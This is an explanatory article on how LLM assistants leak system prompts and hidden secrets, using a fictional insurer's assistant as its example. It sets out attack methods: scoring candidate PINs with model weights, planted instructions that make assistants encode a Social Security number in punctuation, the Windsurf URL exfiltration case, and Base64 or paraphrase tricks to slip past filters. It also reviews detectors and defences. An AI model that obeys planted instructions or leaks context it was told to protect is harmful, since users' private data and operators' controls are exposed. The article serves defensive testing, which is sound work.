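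In another test, closer to the insurer's problem, they gave Opus random selections from one user's stored memories, had it write everyday messages, and trained a classifier to tell whether a particular memory had been in the context. The classifier caught 64% of the memories that were present, but wrongly flagged 32% of those that weren't. At a stricter setting with 2.4% false alarms, it caught 14%, while a language model that looked for the memory in the text caught 8%. In one case, the classifier detected from an email about productivity at work that the user had read two books about adoption, though the email never mentioned them. The effect is real, but someone who relied on this classifier would often be wrong.

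Secret words can leak more visibly. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained its word. The researchers then showed the same model two stories and asked which one went with a given word. Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and Llama 4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some stories were easy to match. When the secret word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

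When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid every theme connected with the word, most of them overcorrected. Opus hid "patience" by writing about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. The guesser now chose the wrong story 75% of the time, so anyone who knew to reverse its answers would be right just as often.

Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the secret word was. Most models' five-paragraph essays also leaked nothing detectable. A secret can only influence choices that the request leaves open, and a request for a claim's status leaves far fewer choices open than a request for a story.

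### Scoring every possible PIN

An attacker who has a copy of the model doesn't need to train a decoder. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and asked for ten random even numbers. Their attacker has the model's weights, knows the wording of the prompt apart from the PIN, and works like this:

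1. Put a candidate PIN into a copy of the prompt.
2. Run the list that the victim's model wrote through the attacker's copy, and record the probability it gives to each token in the list. The copy doesn't write anything new.
3. Average the logarithms of those probabilities.
4. Do the same for the other candidates, and add up each candidate's scores over all the lists collected. The candidate with the highest total is the best guess.

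As a formula, the score for a candidate s is

score(s) = Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ log P(yᵢₜ | prompt containing s, earlier tokens of list i)

where yᵢₜ is token t of list i, and Tᵢ is the number of tokens in that list. Inversion from reported probabilities needs an API that returns them, but this attacker calculates them at home and needs only text from the victim.

Tiny differences between candidates can add up. Suppose a list has 40 tokens, and its average log probability per token is −2.31 with the right PIN and −2.33 with a wrong one. The right PIN then makes the list about 2.2 times as likely (e^0.8). If 20 lists all show the same difference, the right PIN makes them nearly nine million times as likely (e^16).

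In a test with seven options (six PINs and no PIN), a single list from Qwen3-8B was enough to identify the correct option 68.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. The success rate was 59.1% for Phi-3.5-Mini and 44.3% for OLMo-2-7B, each scored with its own weights.

The researchers needed about 20 lists to identify a PIN among all 10,000 possibilities. Scoring every PIN on every list would have taken 200,000 model runs per secret, so they used a search that reduced the possibilities to about 300 candidates. They also discarded every list that contained the PIN, the same digits in another order, or a number that differed from it in one digit, so a filter checking for any of these would not have blocked the remaining lists.

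The attack found 24 of 50 PINs exactly, and the correct PIN was among its top five guesses in 36 cases. With such a small sample, the true rate of exact recovery could plausibly be from 35% to 61%. Checks on the other two models, with only six PINs each, recovered one from Phi and none from OLMo.

Stronger secrecy instructions reduced the leak on Qwen. Warning the model that someone would audit its output for leaks cut the attack's accuracy from 79% to 44% in a test with five options, where chance is 20%. On Opus, the more forceful instruction had increased the leak. An operator can't assume either result will hold for its own model without testing it.

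### Adding noise to the numbers

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried a remedy. Before each token is chosen, their software adds random noise to the scores of the 22 tokens that Qwen uses to write numbers. This blurs the small differences that the attack depends on. They measured the effect on text quality by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better:

| Noise (standard deviation) | PINs recovered | Perplexity, noise on number tokens | Perplexity, noise on all tokens |
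|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 8.30 | 8.30 |
| 2 | 1 of 6 | 8.80 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 10.27 | 252 |

The researchers say this doesn't establish that the remedy works. They used only six PINs, and they ran the model at 16-bit precision without noise but at 8-bit precision with it, so the noise may not be the only reason for the drop.

Perplexity on encyclopedia text may also understate how much the noise degrades the output, because most words in such text aren't numbers. The noise falls on the tokens for claim amounts and dates, which the insurer's assistant has to copy correctly. The noise also doesn't protect secrets that leak through words.

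*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) computes the next-token probabilities with and without the secret, then blends them so that the secret provably can't shift the result by more than a fixed amount. When an attacker had to guess the secret from five candidates, this method cut the success rate from 63% to 26%. Deleting the secret beforehand cut it to 28%, with almost the same text quality.

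### How practical are these attacks?

The attack on Qwen works well only in narrow circumstances. The attacker needs the weights of the same model, because scoring Qwen's lists with Phi or OLMo worked much less well. They also need to know that the secret is a four-digit PIN and to get the assistant to write lists of random numbers.

Fairoze and colleagues attacked large commercial models without needing their weights. But their attacker also has to know the length of the secret and pay for thousands of replies to train the decoder. For Opus, those replies cost at least $54 for two-digit codes and about $5,000 for the best attack on four-digit codes. The attacker pays once per model and can then use the decoder on any number of victims. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* suggests that a weaker stand-in model can sometimes be enough, with up to 80% success against models that process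 both images and text.

A realistic context can also make a secret harder to recover. When the code was one line in a memory file full of other personal details, the recovery rate for two-digit codes from Opus fell from 38% to 3%, compared with 1% by chance. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was still 60%.

Neither study tried to recover a long password containing letters. An attacker who wants an API key would do better to ask for it in the ways that worked on most of the models Serpa and colleagues tested. The insurer has more reason to worry about short secrets, such as whether a claim is under investigation, because an attacker has only two possibilities to tell apart.

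Text filters offer little protection against these leaks, and an attacker who can plant instructions can bypass the filters more directly. Fairoze and colleagues got AI personal assistants to encode a nine-digit Social Security number in their punctuation. Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote the number out, but its punctuation revealed the first digit in 62 of 70 trials and the other eight digits in 29 of those. Opus encoded the number more often, but it also wrote the number out in 69 of 70 trials, where a filter could have caught it.

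### Running a paired test on text

A paired test can detect this kind of leak, which a canary would miss. The tester checks whether changing a protected input can affect an observable output, which is how *AgentSecBench* (2026) explains noninterference, an old principle from computer security. Since a model's replies vary even when the input stays the same, the tester has to compare two sets of replies instead of two single replies.

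*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a way to do this. The insurer's tester can reuse the two fictitious claims from the status-line test, only one of which is under investigation, and ask the same question 50 times about each. Software then measures how similar the replies about one claim are to each other and to the replies about the other claim, and how far these two sets of similarities differ. It shuffles all 100 replies into two random groups and measures again, repeating both steps, say, 999 times. If only nine shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 9) / (1 + 999), or 1%, which is good evidence of a leak.

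Rauba and colleagues warn that finding no difference only means that this measure of similarity didn't detect one. One number missing from a list would hardly change a comparison of meanings. The tester should therefore also compare the length of the replies and how often each number appears, and allow for the higher chance of a false alarm when running several tests.

The tester can also train a classifier on some of the replies and use it to predict which claim the others are about. A score of 60 or better out of 100 would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. The tester should train a second classifier on shuffled labels. If that one does better than chance, something is wrong with the test.

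The choice of requests matters as much as the statistics. The tester should include questions that members really ask, along with requests that leave the model plenty of freedom, such as drafting a letter or listing random reference numbers. Repeating the test without the secrecy instruction can also show whether the instruction is causing the leak.

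## How do you tell whether a leak is real and how much harm it can do?

A paired test can show that a channel carries information about a secret. But a tester who persuades an assistant to print a page of instructions also has to work out whether the model made them up. Suppose the insurer's assistant replies that it helps members, must be polite and accurate, and must not give medical advice. That could be the insurer's system prompt, but almost any model would write the same thing if asked to imagine one.

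### Real prompts and invented ones

There are five common checks:

| Check | What a positive result shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Same text in fresh sessions | The reply isn't a one-off invention | That the text comes from the hidden context |
| Agreement across different questions | The model describes itself consistently | That the description is true |
| Confirmation by the operator | The text is real, if the operator compares it with the deployed version | Anything, if the operator won't answer |
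| Comparison with published or leaked source | How much of that version the tester recovered | How accurate other extractions are |
| A canary in the hidden context | The model disclosed text from its context | That nothing leaked, if the canary doesn't appear |

The repeat has to be in a new session, because in the old one the model can copy its previous answer. Even in a new session, a model may make up the same answer again, much as most models tell the same few jokes. A low temperature makes this more likely.

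When Zheng and colleagues attacked 41 commercial models, they combined the first two checks. Zheng and colleagues turned each extracted prompt into an embedding and calculated

consistency = (similarity with the same technique + similarity with different techniques) / 2

A worked example in their paper shows the weakness of this score. Two techniques each produce a description of an imaginary model. Both descriptions name the same developer and say the model will be helpful and honest and will refuse to help with illegal activities. Their similarity is 0.891, which the paper treats as a successful extraction with high confidence. But models without a system prompt can also describe themselves this way.

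The descriptions can also agree on something false. Of the 11 models that named the wrong developer, six never named the right one, whichever technique the researchers used. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, for models whose prompts aren't public, the score measures agreement and not accuracy. In tests where they knew the real prompt, they report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to it. But the models in those tests all had a prompt to disclose. Testing models without one would show how high an invented prompt can score.

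Specific details are better evidence than overall similarity. Suppose a tester thinks a prompt is as likely to be real as invented. A real prompt would broadly match the text from a second session 95% of the time, and an invented one 40% of the time. A match then raises the chance that the prompt is real to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. If the match includes a rule about claims above $2,000, which invented prompts might share only 1% of the time, the chance rises to about 99%. These percentages are made up, but a tester can estimate how often invented prompts match by asking the same model, without the insurer's prompt, to invent instructions for a health insurer.

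The operator could settle most cases by confirming whether the leak is real, but *RepeatLeakage* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may not want to admit that their prompts have leaked. The paper therefore looks for evidence in the model itself. It argues that a model asked to repeat something copies it from the context rather than drawing on what it learned in training, so a repeated prompt should be genuine.

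To test this, researchers asked three small open models to complete unfinished facts such as "The capital of France is" and to repeat the same sentences. They then added noise to each model's internal representation of a noun. On one set of facts, the probability Llama 3 assigned to the right answer fell from 0.92 to 0.40, while its probability of starting the repetition correctly fell only from 0.75 to 0.69.

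That is weaker support than it looks. Peng and colleagues scored only the first word of each repetition and never added noise to that word, so a model could have started with "The" and then got the country wrong. More importantly, asking a model to repeat its system prompt doesn't rule out invention, because a model without one has nothing to copy.

A canary, a random code that the tester plants in the hidden context, avoids this difficulty. If the code has 16 letters and digits, the chance of a model inventing the same one is about 1 in 8 × 10²⁴. Only someone who can edit the hidden context can plant a canary, which rules out most outside researchers. The test can also miss a leak, because the model may paraphrase everything around the code without repeating the code itself.

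### The comparison with Claude Code's source

Outsiders can rarely compare an extracted prompt with the original. Zheng and colleagues extracted Claude Code's prompts in January 2026 and were able to check them after its source leaked that March. Their project page, *Your system prompt was never a secret* (System Prompt Open, 2026), reports that the extractions matched the leaked source with 85% to 95% accuracy.

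The page gives no formula for these percentages. It does list what went wrong in four comparisons:

- One extraction missed only a restriction on a command for installing software.
- Another added reasons to the output format that weren't in the source.
- In a third, an instruction about completeness was missing and some wording had changed.
- The last missed two entire sections and about 40% of the detailed points on code style.

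These notes suggest that somebody, or perhaps another model, went through the prompts point by point. But nobody can recalculate the result without knowing what counted as a point and how much a missing section lowered it. The versions were also two months apart, so some of the differences may be Anthropic's own edits.

The paper also reports a separate comparison with a clearer method, which found a similarity of 0.94 between embeddings of an extracted subagent prompt and the text that other people had unpacked from the npm package. That score doesn't mean that 94% of the extracted instructions were right. But both texts contain the same strict ban on creating, changing or deleting files, which would be hard to explain if the model had made the prompt up.

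Results varied across other products. Two coding tools, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, have public source code, and the extracted prompts scored 0.872 and 0.671 against it. The prompt extracted from xAI's Grok scored 0.89 against the one xAI had published. The two generic descriptions in the worked example have almost exactly the same similarity, so a score of 0.89 means little until someone reports what an invented prompt would score.

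### A similar text with the opposite meaning

Similarity scores can mislead even when the tester has the original. Li and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two imperfect copies with an original that instructs an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise scheduled events.

The first copy keeps nearly all of the wording but tells the agent to refuse each of these tasks. The second gives the right instruction in different words and puts it in a structured format with tags. These are their scores out of 100:

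| Measure | What it compares | Copy that refuses | Faithful copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short runs of words | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest sequence of shared words, allowing gaps | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| METEOR | Matching words, including variants | 93.79 | 25.30 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings of individual tokens | 96.72 | 86.53 |

BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, is calculated as

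BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of the copy's n-word runs that also occur in the original, and b is a penalty for copies that are too short. Of the 27 words in the copy that refuses, 20 come from the original. The other seven are "must" and three repetitions of "refuse to", and BLEU gives these no more weight than any other words.

Li and colleagues suggest judging an extraction by its structure, its function and its usefulness for a further attack. For structure, a language model picks out the original's key terms, such as those for its identity, subject and restrictions, and the score is the share of them that the copy contains. The score ignores filler like "you are", but it could still miss the problem in the example, because the copy that refuses also mentions the calendar, the meetings and the summary.

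To test whether the extracted prompt works like the real one, the researchers run one copy of the service on each and compare their answers to ordinary requests. An extracted prompt that made the agent refuse to open the calendar would fail. This is the right measure if the operator fears imitation, but it can make a poor extraction look good, because the underlying model would give many of the same answers with no prompt. The tester should also run a copy with an empty prompt as a baseline.

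The measure of usefulness is the increase in another attack's success rate:

adversarial utility = success rate with the extracted prompt − success rate without it

In the chatbot experiment, changing the attack's wording inflated this figure. A fairer baseline would use the new wording with another application's prompt.

These scores matter little if the secret is an API key, because a copy with one wrong character would score nearly 100 on all of them and still be useless to a thief. The tester should decide what the secret is before choosing how to measure its recovery.

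### Canaries in two million prompts

The security company Dragos used canaries on a much larger scale in 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos planted them in two million prompts and found three breaches at AI providers, theft of prompts and ignored privacy settings. The study tested where prompts went after Dragos sent them, not what the models disclosed in their answers.

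The distinction matters because a customer's request may pass through several companies. OpenRouter, for example, forwards requests to providers that run the models, and every company along the way can read the whole prompt. From July to November, Dragos sent prompts that each contained a unique web link and login keys for empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Nobody had a legitimate reason to use those keys. When someone used them anyway, Dragos could look up which prompt had contained them, when it had sent that prompt, to which service and with what privacy settings.

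In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred keys. They tried some of the keys within hours. None of the three providers knew about its breach until Dragos contacted them. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which asks the provider not to store them routinely, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains. Dragos also traced some leaks to resellers who had switched on logging and kept their customers' prompts.

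The links are harder to interpret than the keys. One Chinese lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, later explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and automatically visited some of them. It did this even for requests marked Zero Data Retention, so customers had reason to complain. But a visit to a link shows only that some system read it, and security software routinely visits links. An attempt to log in with a stolen key and add new users is much stronger evidence of an attack.

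A canary key planted in a prompt can't measure how many prompts leaked, because a thief who copies a prompt and never tries the key leaves no trace. The key also identifies only the prompt it came from. To find out which company lost the prompt, the tester has to send different canaries by different routes and compare which ones someone uses.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company removed three providers after the study and took the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. The company removed some of the labels as a precaution, so 125 isn't a count of confirmed leaks. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

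The insurer can use the same idea to test its answers by adding a fictitious member to its claims database, with an email address that appears nowhere else. If the address turns up in another member's chat, the assistant has disclosed the record. If the address receives an email but appears in no chat, the record probably leaked some other way, perhaps through a supplier or a stolen log.

### How serious is it?

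To place a finding on OWASP's scale, which runs from informational to critical, a tester needs to know what got out, who learned it and what that person can now do. For the insurer, the results might look like this:

| What got out | To whom | What it enables | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about tone | Any member | Nothing new, since the answers already show the tone | Informational |
| Names and parameters of tools | Any member | Planning an attack on those tools | Low |
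| The $2,000 rule | Any member | Splitting a large claim to avoid review | Medium |
| A member's fertility treatment | Their employer | Passing them over for promotion | High |
| A working key to the claims database | Anyone | Reading every member's records | Critical |

Changing one column can change the rating. If the insurer cancelled the database key last year, leaking it is an embarrassment. If a tool returns claim records without checking who is asking, leaking the tool's name is much more dangerous. The tester should then report the missing check as a separate finding, because keeping the name secret wouldn't fix it.

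Judging by the study of 1,200 applications, most leaks belong near the top of the table, since only 1.6% of the leaking prompts contained access secrets. A tester shouldn't rate a finding as critical merely because the assistant revealed a long prompt. Small leaks can still do more harm in combination, as when the usage report and the Wi-Fi logs together identify one employee.

Severity and confidence need separate entries in the record. "Possibly an API key, seen once" is a low-confidence finding with potentially critical severity. The insurer should cancel the key before anyone spends a week confirming it, because attackers can act sooner than that, as they did in the Dragos study. The tester should not try to log in with the key, since the operator can check whether it is real without the risk of opening someone's records.

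Zheng and colleagues see prompt extraction mainly as reconnaissance for other attacks. For example, a prompt might allow detailed answers to dangerous questions in an educational context. An attacker who reads this knows to pose as a teacher to get those answers.

In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described such reconnaissance on Windsurf, a code editor with an AI assistant. Its system prompt and tool descriptions revealed a tool that could fetch web pages without asking the developer first. Instructions hidden in a source file could make the assistant read a private file and use this tool to send the contents out as part of a web address. The exposed descriptions helped Rehberger find this attack, but the serious flaw was that the tool could contact any website without approval.

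CVE-2024-5184 is a vulnerability in EmailGPT, an assistant for writing emails. According to the public vulnerability record, an attacker could use prompt injection to take over the service's logic and make it reveal its built-in prompts or carry out unwanted instructions. The prompt leak is part of a larger attack, as people who cite the case say, but the leak and the takeover both result from the same flaw, and the record doesn't show that an attacker needed the leaked prompts to take over the service. Of the two cases, only Windsurf shows a leaked prompt making a further attack easier.

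### Should prompts be secret at all?

Many operators consider a leaked system prompt harmful. Li and colleagues call system prompts critical intellectual property and warn that a thief can copy a service's functions at almost no cost. Peng and colleagues note that developers in OpenAI's GPT Store try to keep their prompts hidden from users. Neither paper measures lost income, though, and calling a prompt intellectual property doesn't settle whether the law protects it. Trade secret law generally requires the owner to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, so an operator whose application reveals its prompt to anyone who asks may struggle to claim that protection.

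The other argument for secrecy is that a published prompt helps attackers plan. It does, as the Windsurf case shows, but this matters less if they can extract the prompt anyway. Zheng and colleagues argue that secrecy isn't achievable with current technology and that publishing extracted prompts helps defenders. Their website has a gallery of extractions from 45 models and coding agents, and they invite the public to submit more. They ask contributors to verify a prompt by checking its consistency, so the gallery may well contain invented prompts. It might also make future checks harder, because a model trained on it could repeat one of those inventions.

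OWASP's position that a system prompt shouldn't be considered a secret is good design advice, but it doesn't mean every operator should publish its prompt. The insurer's $2,000 threshold has some value only while members don't know it, even if the rest of the system works well. The insurer's rules on when to tell members about the complaints procedure are different, because members have a legitimate interest in knowing whether the assistant has been instructed to leave it out. WhatsApp's hidden instruction about regulators is an example.

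A few companies now publish some of their prompts:

- xAI puts prompts for Grok on GitHub. It began in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made Grok raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
- Anthropic has published the main prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. When the developer Simon Willison compared the Claude 4 prompt with a leaked copy in May 2025, the published version lacked the instructions for tools such as web search.
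- Google and OpenAI include the prompts for Gemini CLI and Codex CLI in those tools' public source code, which doesn't cover the Gemini app or ChatGPT.

Publishing the prompt did help when Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025. Readers could find a recent instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI then removed. But xAI later blamed different instructions, which a code update had added by mistake. A published prompt is less useful for accountability when it is incomplete, and outsiders can't easily tell what is missing.

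If a tester repeatedly extracts a specific instruction that isn't in the published system prompt, the company may have left it out or changed the prompt since publishing it, or the model may have invented it. The tester can't tell which from the chat window, but the company can by checking the prompt it deployed that day.

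## Which fixes work, and what do they cost?

The most reliable way to stop an assistant from leaking a secret is to keep the secret out of its context. That isn't always possible, so operators also need fixes that act later. Here they are in the order an operator should try them, with the insurer's assistant as the example:

| Fix | Example | Does it depend on what the model writes? | Main cost |
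|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the secret from the context | The claims software applies the $2,000 rule, and the prompt doesn't mention it | No | The assistant can't explain the rule |
| Check permissions before retrieval | The search covers only documents this member may read | No | Someone has to keep the permissions up to date |
| Restrict the fields returned | The server sends the answer and a random reference | No, except for the answer itself | Developers need a separate log |
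| Check the output | A filter blocks replies that quote staff procedures | Yes, because the model can reword them | Delays and false alarms |
| Change how the model holds its prompt | Learned vectors replace or reinforce the prompt's text | Yes | Training for each prompt, and sometimes worse answers |

The formula y = f(LLM(x | θ)) explains the third column. Removing a secret and checking permissions both change θ, the hidden context. If θ is the same whatever the secret is, so is the probability distribution of the model's output, whatever the user asks. Eric (2026) makes the same point in *Hidden Context Exposure*, a developer's tutorial in Chinese: a model has no access to what the application never put into the request. Restricting fields changes f, the processing between the model and the user. If the server copies only the answer into its response, the model can't put the token count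 back.

The model can still write a secret into its answer or any other text it produces. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* recommends enforcing a format on every form field a model fills in, so that an email field accepts only a valid email address. This blocks a page of instructions, but a short code would still fit before the @ sign.

Removing a rule from the prompt doesn't always make it secret. Once the claims software applies the $2,000 rule, members can still notice which of their claims take longer. But they now need to submit a real claim and bill for each observation, whereas when the rule was in the prompt, they could test an amount by typing a question.

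After Yang and colleagues warned developers about leaks, some deleted personal information from their prompts. Removing secrets also lets an operator publish what remains of the prompt. Willison (2025) argues that hiding a system prompt and tool descriptions withholds "the most useful documentation" from a service's most sophisticated users.

### Is output filtering "the only fix that holds"?

El Yadini makes this claim about the support assistant that leaked internal data when testers asked for raw JSON. The instructions in that assistant's prompt had failed, but a filter on its replies could have caught the leaked fields. In general, how well a filter works depends on how the reply words the secret.

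A simple filter blocks replies that share a 5-gram, a run of five words or tokens, with the prompt. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested such a filter and found that it was not enough to prevent extraction. One reason is that a reply can paraphrase the prompt. If the prompt contains "Claims above $2,000 go to a human reviewer", the filter would catch a reply that repeats that sentence, but not the paraphrase "A person looks at anything over two thousand dollars", which reveals the same rule.

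Encoding the output also defeats a 5-gram filter, though not in the formats that leak most often. Sahu and colleagues got far more leaks with TOML than with Base64, but the filter would catch any TOML reply that copied the prompt's wording. It would miss Base64 output, which shares no words with the prompt. Developers can make the filter decode Base64 first, but an attacker can switch to Morse code or French.

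Praetorian recommends a second model, which can check the meaning of a reply instead of its wording. It costs more, adds a delay and can make mistakes. It also can't detect a secret revealed by what a reply leaves out, such as one number missing from a long list.

The PromptKeeper method detects leaks by comparing the average log probability of a reply's tokens with the values for ordinary replies. If the difference is large enough, it treats the reply as a leak and writes a new one using a dummy prompt. *PromptKeeper* (2024) tested this on hostile requests and on ordinary questions such as "How can you help me?", since the answers to both can reveal a prompt.

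If a filter replaces every leak with the same refusal, an attacker can get the assistant to repeat guesses about its prompt and see which ones the filter blocks. PromptKeeper prevents this by using a dummy prompt to generate a normal-looking reply each time. But after a false alarm, an honest customer also gets a normal-looking reply that the model generated without the operator's instructions.

Removing a secret at source is more reliable than filtering it, and El Yadini is right that a filter is more reliable than instructing the model not to reveal it. If a staff procedure never enters the context, the model can't disclose it as JSON, Base64 or a paraphrase. Filters are most useful for material that the model needs but the customer shouldn't read, such as instructions for handling a complaint.

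### Detecting an attack before the reply

An operator can also check the request, but detectors made for prompt injection don't necessarily catch prompt-leaking attacks. DataSentinel, one such detector, recognised only 38.3% of the prompt-leaking attacks that Yang and colleagues gave it, probably because many looked like ordinary requests to repeat some text.

LeakGauge, from August 2026, uses the model's own reaction to the request. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, describe how it works:

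1. The software adds a fixed sentence after the user's request: "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt."
2. The model doesn't write anything yet. It only calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that sentence.
3. A tiny neural network, with fewer than 500 parameters, turns those numbers into a risk score.
4. If the score is low, the software drops the sentence and the model answers normally, reusing the work it has already done on the request.

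For token zₜ of the added sentence, the network receives

ℓₜ = log P(zₜ | hidden context, request, z₁, ..., zₜ₋₁)

An attack tends to change these probabilities even when the model would then refuse. Zhang and colleagues also tried the opening words of the protected prompt instead of a general sentence about disclosing it. That worked less well, especially when they translated the protected prompts into other languages but left the added words in English.

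With Llama 3.1 8B, LeakGauge caught 96.3% of attacks in a collection it hadn't trained on, while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless requests. The better of two text classifiers caught 87.2%, even after extra training. LeakGauge added about 10 milliseconds per request, whereas asking GPT-4.1 mini to judge each request took more than two seconds.

A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a busy service. If one in 1,000 messages to the insurer is an attack, LeakGauge would catch about 96 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 messages, but it would also flag 4,995 harmless messages. The insurer would do better to give flagged requests a stricter output check than to refuse them all.

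Some harmless requests are also harder to tell apart from attacks. Zhang and colleagues wrote 550 harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as asking the model to split an email into paragraphs while preserving its exact wording. LeakGauge wrongly flagged 5.6% of these on Llama 3.1 8B and 22.2% on GLM-5.2, a much larger model. Changing the added sentence to "The user asks me to reproduce the system prompt" lowered the rate to 9.6% on GLM-5.2 but raised it to 8.9% on Llama. With the new sentence, LeakGauge also caught more attacks on both models.

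The researchers then tested attackers who had a copy of the model and the detector, and could optimise their requests to fool both:

| Sentences the attacker optimised against | Sentences the operator used | Successful leaks caught | Attacks that leaked and got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One | 78.2% | 10.2% |
| One | The same one | 8.0% | 27.5% |
| One | That one and a second | 97.6% | 0.7% |
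| Both | Both | 75.5% | 5.9% |

A second sentence therefore helps a lot, especially if the attacker doesn't know about it. Few attackers would have this much access, but the operator should treat the sentences as secrets and be ready to change them.

LeakGauge needs the log probabilities of tokens in the input, which programs such as vLLM can provide to whoever runs the model. The insurer rents its model, so it could use LeakGauge only if the AI company supplied those probabilities or ran LeakGauge itself.

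### Seven defences on one benchmark

Yang and colleagues compared seven existing defences in June 2026 using their benchmark, LeakBench. It has 50 system prompts based on real ones, about 100 ordinary questions for each prompt, and 200 attacks for each of three small open models. The attacks came from online security communities, handwritten examples in earlier papers, and a program that optimises an attack's wording.

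Four of the defences only change the prompt's text. They insert irrelevant words, put a long meaningless passage at the start, add a fake prompt as a decoy, or tell the model not to quote more than a few words. The other three are PromptKeeper, PromptObfuscation and SysVec. The last two replace the text with learned numbers.

The table gives the range of scores across the models, on a scale from 1 to 10. It also includes two defences that Yang and colleagues tested separately: a plain instruction against disclosure, and AREA, which they designed.

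| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness of answers (higher is better) | Similarity to undefended answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 4.73–6.14 | 6.64–7.64 | 6.61–7.32 |
| Four changes to the text | 5.25–7.09 | 6.00–7.63 | 6.59–7.27 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.53–5.85 | 3.99–5.57 | 4.73–5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation (two models) | 1.12–1.14 | 4.34–5.34 | 4.49–5.16 |
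| SysVec | 1.08–1.95 | 3.98–4.36 | 5.03–5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40–2.06 | 6.27–7.13 | 6.31–6.87 |

Changing the text kept the answers useful but left a lot of leakage. PromptKeeper reduced leakage on two models but did little on Llama 3.1, and it made the answers worse on all three. Yang and colleagues think this is because it relies on ordinary replies having similar probabilities. Replies to open-ended questions vary much more, so it wrongly flags many of them as leaks.

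In contrast, the earlier *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) found that instructions prevented extraction effectively. But it tested only handwritten attacks that tried to get the exact prompt. LeakBench is the better guide to what a determined attacker could do, because it includes optimised attacks and also counts paraphrases.

An instruction is still worth including because it costs almost nothing and stops some attempts. Its wording matters too. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite system prompts and found that even small changes could greatly reduce leakage. In *PSM* (2025), a language model searches for wording that reduces leakage without making the prompt less useful. Neither method needs access to the model's weights, so the insurer could use them with a rented model.

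LeakBench's result for SysVec conflicts with the results SysVec's designers reported. In *You Can't Steal Nothing*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe SysVec as a way to remove the system prompt from the context and instead add vectors inside the model that represent the prompt's effect. They report that this preserves the model's abilities and improves its general instruction-following. On LeakBench, however, SysVec had the lowest usefulness score on every model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the vectors being learned from a limited set of examples, which can't cover every rule in a complicated prompt. That is plausible, but Yang and colleagues were also promoting a competing defence, so an independent comparison would be useful.

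### How AREA's learned prompt works

AREA leaves the system prompt in place. It adds an instruction against disclosure, followed by eight learned vectors that occupy the positions of eight tokens but don't correspond to any words. The user's message comes after them. Training adjusts the vectors and leaves the model unchanged, using a combined penalty:

penalty = attention penalty + 0.5 · refusal penalty + usability penalty

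The attention penalty is designed to counter attention drift, in which the model attends more to the attacker's request than to the instruction. It equals

−log (A_def / A_user)

where A_def and A_user are the average attention that the first token of the reply gives to the instruction and to the user's message. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to A_user to avoid dividing by zero.) The penalty falls as the instruction gets a larger share. Yang and colleagues calculate it only on harmless questions, so that the vectors don't just learn to recognise particular attacks.

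The refusal penalty falls as the model becomes more likely to answer 20 sample attacks with a set phrase. The researchers' example is "Sorry, bro! Not possible." The usability penalty increases with how much the defence changes the model's token probabilities on harmless questions.

Training takes about nine minutes per prompt on a single high-end chip, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for SysVec and PromptObfuscation. The operator has to repeat it whenever the prompt changes and needs to be able to feed vectors directly into the model, which rented models don't normally allow.

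On LeakBench, AREA leaked slightly more than SysVec but gave much more useful answers. The pattern was similar on larger models, including two with more than 70 billion parameters. However, these are the designers' own tests, and another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned the scores in the table. The main results leave out the undefended models, so we can't tell from them how much AREA itself reduces usefulness.

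Yang and colleagues also tested attacks designed with AREA in mind. Four kinds, including long distracting introductions and requests for encoded text, scored between 6.09 and 7.54 for leakage without a defence and at most 1.34 with AREA. They then had a language model revise its attacks over 90 rounds, keeping the attempts from each round that produced text closest to the real prompt. Under these attacks, replies leaked much of the prompt's meaning despite AREA, mostly as paraphrase. Their similarity to the prompt reached about 0.67 on a scale where 1 means the same, roughly what a plain instruction had scored on LeakBench.

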